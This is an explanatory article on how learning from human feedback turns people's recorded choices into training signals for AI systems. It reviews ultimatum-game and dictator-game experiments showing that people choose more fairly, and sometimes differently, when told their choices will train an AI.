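# How human behaviour changes during AI training, and what this does to training data

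## What does learning from human feedback assume about people?

Learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training AI systems on records of what people choose, rate or do. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal as a formula. Nobody has a formula for a tactful email or a clear explanation of a tax rule, but most people can say which of two drafts they prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook still under revision, argues that one of the main reasons the approach works as well as it does is that judging is easier than writing.

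Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn partly from such records, as do the recommender systems that pick the next video or song. Their designers treat the records as evidence of what people want. The quality of that evidence depends on what people were doing when they produced it, and in experiments people chose differently when they knew an AI was learning from them.

### What people supply

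A *recorded choice* is any choice, rating, click or demonstration by a person that someone stores and uses to train an AI. For chat assistants, many of these records come from raters, people who compare or score AI outputs to produce training data (many papers call them annotators). A rater might score a single answer from 1 to 5. More often, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and compares them on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow a tie. Lambert notes that engineers usually discard the fine gradations and keep only which answer the rater preferred. In the format that Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* specifies for customers, each record contains a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred, but not the rater's reason for preferring it.

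A demonstration is a record of somebody doing the task, such as writing the answer the model should have given or driving a car while a computer logs the steering. The first chat assistants depended heavily on answers that people wrote. Lambert reports that AI models now write most of this material because they produce better answers at scale than most human writers can, except on some of the hardest problems.

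Ordinary use leaves records too. People press a thumbs-up button, like a post, or keep one of several generated images. They also leave traces without meaning to express anything, such as how long they watched, when they closed the tab, or whether they asked the same question again. These traces are plentiful and cost little to collect, but they are hard to interpret. Someone who spends ten minutes on a page may be absorbed or lost. Lambert criticises designers for adopting such measures without asking how the measurement will interact with the setting it comes from once the trained system is back in use there.

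### From a pair of answers to a tuned model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a reward model. This second model is fitted to human judgments and predicts how highly people would rate an output. The standard procedure goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022.

The process starts with a language model that has only learned to continue text. Lambert gives one such model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies the right name, then drifts into executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Engineers therefore begin with instruction tuning, in which they train the model on roughly 10,000 question-and-answer examples, mostly written by people, until it answers questions in the expected form.

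In the simplest version of the next step, the instruction-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt, and a rater picks one. For InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI broke every ranking down into pairs. The engineers then take a copy of the language model and add a small layer so that it outputs a single number for any answer. They train this reward model on the pairs until it tends to give the higher number to the answer the rater chose. The reward model can then score answers that no one has read, which is why the method scales. It also means that judgments on tens of thousands of prompts stand in for human opinion about everything the assistant will later write.

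No rater takes part in the last stage. The language model answers a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The engineers add a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, because the reward model is only a proxy. Pushing too hard on its score leads to over-optimisation, in which scores keep rising but the answers don't improve. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. It relies on the same assumption about how people choose, so flaws in the pairs affect it too.

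### Where human judgment still enters

RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and much programming, a computer can check the answer, and developers reward the model for passing the check. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, takes up a growing share of training effort. Developers still use human preferences for qualities that no program can verify, such as whether an apology sounds sincere. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mainly on checkable problems, but the final stage also used reward models for general preferences.

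AI-written feedback competes more directly with human feedback, since a language model does the rater's own job. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and an AI comparison less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a model compares two answers using a principle from a written list. People contribute their judgment once, by writing the list, and the model applies it thousands of times. Some research finds that it works best to send most comparisons to an AI and the difficult ones to people. Lambert concludes that AI-written data has largely replaced human data for demonstrations, but that the picture is mixed for preference data, where academic studies find the AI version about as good, yet the leading companies still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

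The companies' own disclosures support this. Developers of general-purpose models publish summaries of their training data for the European Union. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, includes preference data for reinforcement learning. Anthropic may also train on chats and coding sessions if the user gives feedback, for example with the thumbs buttons, or otherwise allows it. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data and user chats with the Gemini apps among the sources for the Gemini 3 Pro family. The human sources in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) include interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, subject to the user's settings, and material that experienced professionals created to represent real office work. OpenAI's undated overview, *Privacy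 designed with intelligence*, lists the sources of RLHF feedback as AI trainers, red teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults), employees, and users whose settings permit it.

None of the three summaries gives proportions, and Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, still calls the role of human feedback central. That seems fair, though "central" may mean anything from most of the data to a small, carefully chosen part of it.

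### The standard choice model

To get from "the rater picked A" to a number, the engineers need a choice model, meaning an assumed rule that links what a person values to what the person chooses. Nearly everyone uses the same one:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(rA − rB)))

P(A over B) is the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B. The rewards rA and rB are single numbers for how much the person values each answer, and exp is the exponential function. The *rationality parameter*, b, sets how reliably people pick the answer they value more. When b is zero, they choose at random, with equal chances for each answer, whatever the rewards are. When b is very large, they almost always pick the one they value more, even if the difference is small.

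Suppose that 100 raters compare A with B, that 70 choose A, and that b is 1. Putting 0.7 on the left-hand side and solving for the difference gives

rA − rB = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

The formula turns a 70 to 30 split into a reward gap of 0.85, an even split into a gap of zero, and a 90 to 10 split into a gap of about 2.2. Its predictions depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change them.

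In practice, training finds the scores by minimising a penalty rather than by solving the equation for each pair. The reward model assigns scores to the two answers, the formula turns them into a probability, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the answer the rater picked. With the 70 to 30 split, the average penalty is 0.69 for a score gap of 0 and 0.73 for a gap of 2. It is lowest, at 0.61, for a gap of 0.85. Training therefore moves the scores towards values that reproduce the observed shares, regardless of why raters chose as they did.

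Raters' choices determine only the product of b and the gap, so if b were 2, the same 70 raters would imply a gap of 0.42. Someone therefore has to choose b beforehand. The version Lambert presents, known as the Bradley-Terry model, leaves b out, which amounts to setting it to 1 for every rater and every question. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) objects that a fixed b treats every departure from a person's real preference as uniform noise.

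The formula also predicts preferences between pairs of answers that nobody has compared. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the gaps in score add up to 1.69, and the formula predicts that about 84% will prefer A to C. People may well not behave this way. Lambert points out that measured preferences can be inconsistent in how they order the options, especially in complicated settings.

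### Four assumptions about the rater

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that RLHF assumes that each person has a preference about the answers, that the rating task captures it, and that pooling the ratings of people who disagree recovers the true signal. This section divides these ideas slightly differently, into four assumptions.

**Learning from human feedback assumes that the person has a preference.** A rater shown two routine replies to a greeting may have no preference, but the task requires a choice, and that choice is recorded like any other. Behavioural scientists have long doubted that people have ready-made preferences on harder questions either.

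Learning from human feedback assumes that the rating task captures what raters prefer. But when raters are asked which answer is more helpful, one may look for information, another for emotional support, and a third for something to act on. These different readings of the question will look like differences in taste in the data. Paid raters also work from detailed written instructions, and Lambert lists it as an open question whether they follow those instructions or their own values. If they follow the instructions faithfully, the reward model learns something closer to the preferences of whoever wrote them.

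**Learning from human feedback assumes that recording a choice does not change it.** Ghafouri and colleagues would presumably treat this as part of the validity of the task, but it can fail separately. A rater can hold a firm preference and understand the question perfectly, yet answer differently because of how the answer will be used. Raters who think of their click as teaching a machine have an additional reason to pick one answer over the other. The formula assigns rewards to the two answers on the screen and has no term for the consequences of recording the choice.

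**Errors are random.** The formula allows for mistakes, and b controls how common they are, but it assumes they are not biased in one direction. It also treats each judgment as independent of the one before, although a rater who has worked through two hundred pairs may be applying a different standard by the end.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the assumptions probably hold for many rating tasks, especially where one answer is plainly better than the other. If one answer solves an equation and the other gets it wrong, it hardly matters what the rater had in mind. They worry about judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, which depend on values and have loose criteria.

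### Random error and systematic distortion

*Random error* is variation in answers that has no consistent direction, such as when a tired rater sometimes hits the wrong button. It averages out over many answers. *Systematic distortion* is a shift in a consistent direction, such as when raters tend to favour the longer answer whether or not it is better. Collecting ten times as many judgments reduces random error but does not remove systematic distortion, so the result is a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

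The recorded shares do not show which of the two is at work. In the 70 to 30 split, for example, every rater might lean mildly towards A, or 70 raters might firmly want A while 30 firmly want B. Perhaps no rater has a preference, but 40 click whichever option is on the left, which is always A, and the other 60 divide evenly. Or 55 might like A better, while another 15 pick it because they want the AI to learn it. The formula returns 0.85 in all four cases. Ghafouri and colleagues defend training on a genuine weak preference, such as one that favours A in three contexts out of four. They object that the usual models cannot distinguish it from having no preference, or from answers that follow the wording or order of the options.

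Practitioners have tended to be relaxed about this. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", meaning it has a lot of random error and little systematic distortion, while AI feedback is the reverse. The rule may be right as a comparison between the two sources, but it is less reassuring as a description of people. Lambert's own list of known problems includes raters who judge an answer by its opening and raters who reward length or flattery. Some of these distortions can end up in the trained model.

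To judge how far a record has shifted, we need to compare it with the *baseline preference*, which is what a person would choose in the same situation if the choice were not training an AI. Suppose a man opens a video service after work and would watch a baking contest if his choice had no effect on later recommendations. He knows that the service learns from what he watches, and he doesn't want a month of baking videos, so he puts on a documentary about bridges. The recorded choice is the documentary, and the baseline preference is the baking contest. Some evenings he also taps the wrong picture, but those errors go in both directions and matter little over a year. His deliberate choices shift the record the same way every time, so more data will only increase the service's confidence in the mistaken prediction that he loves engineering.

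Which of the two programmes he really values is a separate question. He may think, on reflection, that he ought to watch fewer baking contests, in which case the documentary is closer to his considered view than the baseline is. *Who's in Charge?* raises the related concern that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences, so a model trained on them may fail people's long-term interests. That could be true even of data from raters who never thought about the AI.

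Horter and colleagues seek a third kind of preference, the one a person would express without cognitive bias. Their lead example is a classic puzzle about Linda, a former philosophy student with a record of activism. Most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. People make this systematic error even when they aren't training an AI, so it is part of the baseline preference too, and hiding the training from raters would not remove it.

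## Do people choose differently when told they are training an AI?

People do choose differently in at least one bargaining game. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis have repeatedly found that people turn down more unfair offers of money when they believe an AI will learn from their answers. Treiman got the idea from her own social media feed, where she swiped past some videos on purpose so that the algorithm would show her fewer like them, according to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, a reprinted newspaper report.

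To find out whether other people do something similar, the researchers gave two groups the same choices and told only one group that its choices would train an AI. The difference between the groups is the *awareness effect*, the change in people's choices caused by telling them this. The researchers use the other group's choices to estimate the baseline preference.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, which dates from 1982, one player, the proposer, proposes how to divide a sum of money, such as $10, with another player, the responder. If the responder accepts the offer, both players receive their shares. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything, so refusing an offer of $2 costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8.

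Responders often reject offers below 20% of the total, and proposers offer around 40% on average, according to the summary of earlier results in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026). A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. One prominent explanation for the rejections is that low offers make responders angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer.

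The game suits the study of AI training because every answer is yes or no and every refusal costs the responder a known amount of money. Refusals could also affect what an AI proposer learns to offer. Suppose an AI is built to keep as much of the $10 as it can, and its training data show people accepting $4 in 95% of cases and $2 in 80%. Offering $4 earns it $5.70 on average (95% of $6), and offering $2 earns it $6.40 (80% of $8), so it offers $2. If the people who trained it had accepted $2 only 60% of the time, the low offer would earn $4.80 and the AI would do better to offer $4. A responder who expects the AI to learn this way has a reason to refuse $2 during training.

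### Training an AI for oneself

For the first experiment in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recruited 217 people online. They excluded four who had refreshed the page and seen both versions of the task, leaving 110 in the training group and 103 in the control group. Everyone played 24 rounds as the responder, 12 with an AI as the proposer and 12 with another participant. Offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers classed $1 to $3 as unfair and $4 to $6 as fair.

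Both groups heard that they could return for a follow-up session within a few weeks. Only the training group learned that their responses would train an AI and that they would face this AI when they returned. The training group also saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" in every round.

The training group rejected more of the unfair offers than the control group did (p = 0.01) but accepted fair offers about as often (p = 0.58). This difference in the notice's effect on the two kinds of offer was statistically significant (interaction between training and fairness, F = 8.97, p = 0.003). The evidence that the training group accepted fewer offers overall was weaker, with p = 0.04 in one statistical model and p = 0.064 in another.

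The 2023 paper shows acceptance rates only in graphs, but its test statistics and group sizes allow a rough estimate of the effect. For unfair offers, the groups differed by a modest 0.36 or so standard deviations. If acceptance rates followed a bell curve, the average member of the training group would have rejected more unfair offers than about 64% of the control group.

Participants in Treiman and colleagues' study treated AI and human proposers alike, which is unusual. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that, in all five games it studied, people made choices that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), by contrast, people who thought they were playing the ultimatum game against an AI made choices closer to those that earn the most money. Treiman and colleagues suspect that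 their anonymous silhouettes made the human partners seem too abstract for participants to treat them differently from the AI. A dislike of AI opponents cannot explain the awareness effect here, because both groups met the same mixture of partners and the training notice appeared with human offers as well as AI ones.

### Training an AI for other people

Members of the training group might have refused low offers to increase their own later earnings. Each participant received a bonus of 5% of the earnings from one randomly chosen round, and the rate would rise to 15% in the follow-up session. If a better-trained AI offered $5 instead of $2 in the chosen round of that session, the participant would earn an extra 45 cents, much more than they would lose by refusing a few low offers in the first session.

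The second experiment therefore added a group who would never meet the AI they trained. Treiman and colleagues told 127 people that they would face the AI themselves, told 107 that only other participants would, and told 101 nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group (p < 0.001 for each) and did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.69).

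The two training groups may have behaved differently even though the difference between them was not significant. By the same rough calculation as before, people training for themselves differed from the control group by about 0.62 standard deviations, and people training for others by about 0.69. The gap between the two training groups was about 0.05, plus or minus roughly 0.26. Personal gain could still explain part of the effect among people training for themselves, but probably not much more than half.

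The people training for others may also have hoped that other participants would train a fair AI for them in return, since they too were coming back. Treiman and colleagues raise this possibility. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes a further version in which nobody in the study would meet the trained AI. The results were very similar, which makes this explanation less likely.

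The two experiments had different results for fair offers. In the second, both training groups also accepted fewer fair offers than the control group (p < 0.001 when training for themselves, p = 0.04 when training for others). The researchers attribute this mainly to offers of $4, since the groups did not differ on higher ones. In the first experiment, the training and control groups accepted $4 equally often. Human proposers usually offer about this share (40%), so trainers in the second experiment were sometimes refusing an ordinary offer. The evidence that training makes people stricter about very low offers is fairly consistent, but the amount at which this effect stops is less certain.

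The size of the effect is uncertain too. People training an AI for themselves received the same instructions in both experiments, but the estimated effect on unfair offers was 0.36 standard deviations in the first and 0.62 in the second. With groups of this size, chance alone could produce that gap.

### What a rejection cost

The university's own announcement, WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, puts the price of fairness at "a few bucks". At the bonus rates of the 2023 experiments it was a few cents. Rejecting a $3 offer forfeited a bonus of 15 cents, and only if that round was the one drawn from the 24:

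15 cents × 1/24 ≈ 0.6 cents

Rejecting every unfair offer would have cost someone about 5 cents on average, assuming each amount came up four times, compared with basic pay of about 85 cents for the six-minute task. People in the control group rejected some unfair offers too, so the additional rejections that make up the awareness effect cost even less.

When so little money is at stake, almost any motive is strong enough to change a choice. A participant might care about fair AI, be curious, or want to give the researchers the result they seem to be looking for. The experiments show that people will give up a little money to influence an AI, but they can't show whether people would give up a lot.

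Larger sums might well change the result. Polachek and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in Northeast India in which 916 people played the ultimatum game for stakes worth between 1.6 and 1,600 hours of local wages. As the stakes rose, responders became less likely to reject low offers, although later researchers have warned that the sample was too small to be conclusive. No AI was learning from those players, so the experiment concerns rejection in general. If both trainers and non-trainers accept more low offers when the stakes are high, the difference between them could shrink or stay the same. Treiman and colleagues propose raising the rewards step by step to find the point at which people stop giving up money to train the AI.

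The low stakes matter less when applying the result to chat assistants. Paid raters who compare two answers usually earn the same whichever one they pick, so they lose nothing by choosing the answer they want the AI to learn. In that respect, the experiments resemble ordinary rating work more closely than a high-stakes version would. They are less informative about shopping or driving, where people could lose real money or time by making a choice for the AI's benefit.

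### The 2024 studies and the webcam

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU. In all five, people changed their behaviour to train an AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit directly.

Two of the designs in the 2024 paper repeat those of 2023. In one, participants would meet the AI themselves, and in the other, only other people would. The 2023 experiments had already included follow-up sessions, whose results the researchers held back, so the 2024 paper may cover some of the same participants. Adding the two 2023 experiments to the five 2024 studies could therefore count some of the evidence twice.

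In another version, the researchers removed the webcam icon that had reminded the training group an AI was learning from them. The icon might also have made participants feel watched, and people who feel watched may behave more fairly whether or not a machine is learning. GovTech reports that without the icon, participants who were training an AI still gave up money to make it fairer.

The picture therefore can't be the whole explanation, but people can also feel observed without a picture. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants did a task with AI recommendations, and their pay depended only on their performance. Some learned that a member of the research team would review how they used the AI. When the recommendation differed from their first answer, people in the control group switched to it 79% of the time. Those expecting a review switched 6.9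 percentage points less often and performed worse.

Telling people that their answers will train an AI also implies that someone or something will examine those answers. An experiment could separate the two influences by adding a group who know that a researcher will read each of their choices but that no AI will learn from them. If this group rejected as many unfair offers as the people training the AI, knowing that their choices would be examined would be enough to explain the result.

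### Why the change outlasted the training

Participants played again two or three days after the first session, and this time the researchers told them they were no longer training an AI. GovTech reports that people who had trained an AI earlier played the same way as before, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that this way of playing "had become habitual".

Whatever the cause, this makes it harder to measure baseline preferences. A company might ask its raters to judge one batch of answers for training and a second batch that won't be used for training, then compare the two. If the raters carry their changed behaviour into the second batch, the results will match, and the company will wrongly conclude that awareness of training had no effect. To get a true baseline, it would need a separate group of people who had never trained an AI.

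The claim about habit is harder to establish. Psychologists usually define a habit as a response that repetition has tied to a particular setting, so that it comes automatically even when it no longer serves a purpose. Kool points out that the changed behaviour continued after the reason for it had gone. But the first session took only around five minutes, which leaves little time for repetition to build a habit.

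A simpler explanation is that people remembered what they had done and wanted to be consistent. Someone who refused $3 on Monday may refuse it again on Wednesday because accepting would seem arbitrary, or because reusing a rule is easier than thinking the problem through again. Changing the screen layout and the response keys should weaken a habit in the strict sense, but not a remembered rule.

The first session might also have changed what participants considered fair. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* describes an ultimatum game experiment that measured rejections before and after a learning phase, and finds that people can come to dislike unequal splits by learning about someone else's preferences. Something similar could happen to a person who spends 24 rounds considering which offers an AI ought to make. In that case, the choices in the second session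 would reflect a new preference, and calling them leftovers from training would be misleading.

The offers people see early in the game can change which offers they accept later, even when the game doesn't involve AI. In *Neural correlates of decision making after unfair treatment*, 27 people played one block of mostly fair offers and one of mostly unfair offers. Those who started with the fair block rejected 35% of offers across the experiment, compared with 19% for those who started with the unfair block. This can't by itself explain the persistence that Treiman and colleagues found, because their groups saw the same range of offers in the first session.

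Expectations could also play a part, because people who believed they had taught an AI to be fair may have been especially annoyed by low offers when they returned. If so, the difference should be largest among people who trained the AI for themselves, and should appear mainly when the AI is the proposer. If the people who cared most about fairness were more likely to return after training an AI than after playing an ordinary game, the groups would also differ in the second session, even if nobody had formed a habit.

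### What participants believed about the AI

In the 2023 experiments, Treiman and colleagues told participants that an AI would learn from their responses, but not how. They acknowledge that it could have learned to maximise its own earnings, to minimise the participant's, or to make fair offers. Participants had to guess, and their guesses may have determined their choices. Someone who thought the AI would look for the lowest acceptable offer had a clear reason to reject an offer of $2, while someone who thought it would imitate them may have wanted to set a good example. The measured effect is an average over these guesses, and a more specific notice could have made it larger or smaller. The researchers predict that people would punish low offers more if they knew that the AI was trying to maximise its own reward.

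The 2023 paper does not say whether any AI was trained on the responses, and it describes no model, learning algorithm or training run. The experiments therefore measure what people do when they believe an AI will learn from them. This is enough to establish an awareness effect, but the experiments don't test whether a model trained on these choices would make fairer offers.

These results also don't show that the effect is specific to AI. To test that, researchers would need another group whose choices would teach a person, such as a trainee negotiator. Some evidence from a related problem suggests that people might respond similarly in that case. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants could take a guaranteed reward together with a second box, or give up the reward and take only the box. Some were told that an AI had set the contents of the box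 by predicting their choice, and others that a random wheel had set them. With the AI, 45% gave up the guaranteed reward, or 42% if they had first exchanged messages with it. Both figures were substantially higher than with the wheel. In other scenarios, predictions by human experts influenced choices somewhat more than predictions by an AI. These participants were responding to a prediction and weren't training anything, but the comparison shows why studies of AI training should include a group training a person.

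The effect may also depend on the choice of game. Most people agree that an even split of $10 is fair and that an offer of $1 is not, so participants who want to improve the AI will tend to change their choices in the same way. Treiman and colleagues limit their conclusions to situations that resemble the ultimatum game, and say it is unclear whether the effect would appear in others, such as the dictator game, where the second player cannot refuse. Raters comparing two explanations of a tax rule may not share an idea of what the AI should learn, so knowing that they are training it could change their choices in different ways.

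### Replications in 2025 and 2026

The same three researchers found the effect again in three more experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025). These experiments also used the ultimatum game, and examined whether people rely on intuition when they train an AI. A study by a different team using a different task would be a stronger test of the effect than further variations by the same team.

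Privacy rules increasingly require companies to disclose AI training and ask for consent. The most recent study, *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), therefore gave some participants the chance to agree to the training and to read about how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most agreed, but most chose not to read the information. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers, but those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. In a second experiment, a detailed notice led to about the same reading time and the same change in behaviour as a brief one.

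Knowing that an AI is learning was therefore not enough to change people's choices in this setting. In the earlier experiments, the training group saw a reminder in every round and couldn't easily ignore it, which may explain the different results. Participants in the 2026 study also chose whether to read the notice. People who care about fairness may be more likely both to read it and to refuse a low offer, so some of the difference between readers and non-readers may have existed before anyone opened the notice.

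## Why do people change their choices when training an AI, and when do they not?

Someone might refuse $2 while an AI is learning for any of several reasons, and each reason leads to a different prediction about when other people will change their choices too.

People may want the AI to be fair. If so, we would expect them to make an effort to train it to be fair even if they will never encounter it, and to make more effort when it will affect more people.

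People may change their choices when training an AI because they expect to gain from it later. This motive should disappear when only other people will deal with the AI, and it should reverse when the trainer would profit from an AI that accepts bad offers.

People may change their choices because they feel responsible for what the AI does. This is similar to wanting a fair AI, but it concerns their own part in the outcome. Someone who cares only about the outcome should try less hard roughly in proportion as their influence over it falls, whereas someone who wants a clear conscience may try less hard as soon as another person shares the blame.

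People who refuse more low offers when training an AI may be following an intuition. An offer of $2 out of $10 feels insulting, and a reminder that their answers will train an AI might strengthen that feeling without making them think about what the AI will do with those answers. If so, they should refuse about as often whatever the AI is for.

Finally, participants may be choosing whatever they think the researchers want, which psychologists call experimenter demand.

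### An AI that answers offers

In the earlier ultimatum game experiments, the AI was learning to make offers, so it could make sense to refuse $2 to get better offers later. In three 2025 experiments by Treiman and colleagues, participants again accepted or rejected offers, but those in the training groups were told that the AI would learn to respond to offers instead. In the follow-up session, it would respond to proposals from the trainers or from other participants.

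This changes what a trainer who wants money should do. Suppose a trainer is offered $2. If they accept, they get $2 now, and if the AI learns to accept such offers, they can later propose the same split and keep $8. If they refuse, they get nothing now and help train an AI that refuses $2, so they may later have to offer it $4 and keep $6. Accepting earns $10 over the two sessions, compared with $6 for refusing, so a trainer who only wants money has no reason to refuse.

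Participants still rejected unfair offers when the AI was learning to answer offers rather than make them. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI lean towards intuition, which they link to social norms, and away from deliberate calculation of personal gain. The strength of the design is that it separates offence from self-interest as motives for refusing a low offer. Someone might refuse $2 for either reason when the AI is learning to make offers, but only out of offence when it is learning to answer them.

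Other research on the ultimatum game makes the conclusion more plausible. Calvillo and Burgeno (2015), in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, found that people with a stronger tendency to check a tempting first answer before giving it were more likely to accept unfair offers. Bieleke, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2017) describe a growing literature in which relying on intuition or on reflection consistently affects whether people accept such offers. However, neither finding shows that a notice about AI training makes people rely more on intuition.

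The 2025 experiments are stronger evidence against personal gain than for intuition, because careful thought about fairness could produce the same refusals. A participant might reason that an AI that accepts $2 will encourage people to exploit it, and that it should learn to refuse. Confusion could also explain the refusals. Trainers had to remember that they were answering offers now but might be making them later, and anyone who missed the switch might have refused $2 in the hope of better offers from the AI.

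Response times would help separate these possibilities. If refusals come from a quick reaction, making people wait before they answer should reduce the difference between trainers and non-trainers. If they come from a considered view about how an AI should behave, a delay should leave the difference unchanged or even increase it.

### Teaching an algorithm to share

Choices in the ultimatum game reflect anger and bargaining as well as fairness. In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, decides how to divide some money, and the other, the receiver, cannot refuse the split. Proposers in the ultimatum game typically offer more than dictators give, which suggests that they are generous partly because they fear a refusal.

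In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) used this game to train an actual algorithm. They recruited students at Goethe University Frankfurt for online sessions in the summer of 2020. Everyone first completed five tedious tasks, searching for sequences of digits in grids of zeros and ones, so both members of each pair had earned the money that one of them would divide. The role of dictator was assigned by chance, so a dictator who took more than a fair share was exploiting that luck.

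Each dictator then made 30 choices between two ways of dividing points with the receiver, where 100 points were worth one euro. Option X always gave the dictator at least as many points as option Y. In many of the choices, X was better for the dictator and Y was better for the receiver. How often dictators chose X in these cases is the clearest measure of selfishness, because in the other cases X might not leave the receiver with fewer points.

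An algorithm made a 31st choice by predicting which of two new options the dictator would pick. The algorithm was a random forest of ten decision trees, each a chain of simple rules learned from part of the data on the dictator's 30 choices, and it adopted the answer that most of the trees gave. The researchers paid both players for this choice and for one of the 30 earlier ones, drawn at random, so the algorithm's decision mattered as much to the players' earnings as all the dictator's own decisions together. Everyone knew this from the start.

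### When the data affect a future group

Klockmann and colleagues divided 161 dictators into five groups, which differed in whom the algorithm would affect and what the dictator stood to gain or lose.

| What the dictator's choices affected | Dictators | Selfish choices in conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's choice for the dictator's own pair | 34 | 66.0% |
| The same, plus its choice for a future pair | 34 | 68.3% |
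| The same, and the dictator later receives half of what the future dictator gets | 30 | 73.0% |
| The same, but with a 50% chance of receiving half of the future receiver's payoff instead | 31 | 48.4% |
| Own pair only, with a 50% chance that dictator and receiver swap payoffs from the algorithm's choice | 32 | 58.2% |

Telling dictators that their data would help to decide the pay of two strangers had no detectable effect on how selfish they were (p = 0.71). This is evidence against the idea that people training an AI mainly care about how it will treat others, but not strong evidence, because the groups were small. Based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the true effect could be anywhere from about 10 percentage points less selfishness to 15 more.

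Dictators chose selfishly less often when they might end up in the worse position. Among those with a stake in the future pair's earnings, selfish choices fell from 73.0% to 48.4% when they had an even chance of receiving the future receiver's payoff (p < 0.001).

Self-interest explains some of this, but the amounts are too small to explain it all. Count the dictator's payment from one of the 30 choices as one unit, the payment from the algorithm's choice as another, and the later payment as half a unit. Only the half unit might depend on the receiver's payoff, and only with a probability of 50%:

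(0.5 × 0.5) / 2.5 = 10%

Dictators had a tenth of their expected income tied to the receiver's payoff. If they had cared only about money, they would have chosen X in 80% of the 30 choices, but they chose it in 59%.

For the group in the last row of the table, more money depended on the receiver's payoff, about 25% of expected income. These dictators were somewhat less generous than the ones who might receive the future receiver's payoff (58.2% against 48.4%, p = 0.04), although self-interest should have made them more generous. Klockmann and colleagues take this as a sign that dictators care about future players once their own position is uncertain. The evidence is fragile, because this difference was no longer significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons, while the fall from 73.0% to 48.4% remained significant.

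The researchers compare the result to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose for a society if they did not know their place in it. Dictators who might later be paid like a receiver had a reason to consider the division from the receiver's side. They were then much more generous than the risk to their own pay justified.

Dictators facing this risk also took longer to choose, averaging 13.9 seconds, compared with 9.9 seconds for those whose later payment was certain to follow the future dictator's. Both figures include a compulsory three-second wait. The longer times fit poorly with the idea that fairness towards an AI's future partners is a quick reaction, although people may also be slow because they are torn. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is better treated as a lead for later work. Both accounts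 could also be right about their own game, since people may refuse an insulting offer quickly but need some thought before giving up their own money for somebody else.

### One trainer among a hundred

Most AI systems learn from many people at once. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) uses the same game but varies how much each dictator's choices count in the training. "Pivotality" is how much an outcome depends on one person. The study covers 127 dictators, including the 34 sole trainers from the first row of the previous table.

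| Data behind the algorithm's choice for the dictator's pair | Dictators | Selfish choices in conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator's own choices only | 34 | 66.0% |
| Another dictator's choices only, while the dictator's own train the algorithm for a different pair | 30 | 68.5% |
| Half from the dictator, half from one earlier dictator | 34 | 80.1% |
| 1% from the dictator, 99% from 99 earlier dictators | 29 | 80.3% |

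Dictators whose data made up 1% of the total were about 14 percentage points more selfish than sole trainers (p = 0.02), as were those who shared the training with one other person (p = 0.01).

Money is not the main reason people who supply 1% of the data take more for themselves. They can hardly affect what the algorithm will pay them, so they might take more beforehand to make up for it. But the dictators who trained the algorithm for a different pair had no influence over their own payment from it, and they were about as generous as the sole trainers (p = 0.69). Both groups were fully responsible for somebody's outcome.

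This result agrees with the refusals of 2025 and with the ultimatum game experiments, in which people training an AI for others rejected about as many unfair offers as people training one for themselves. In all three designs, expected profit poorly predicted how people trained the AI.

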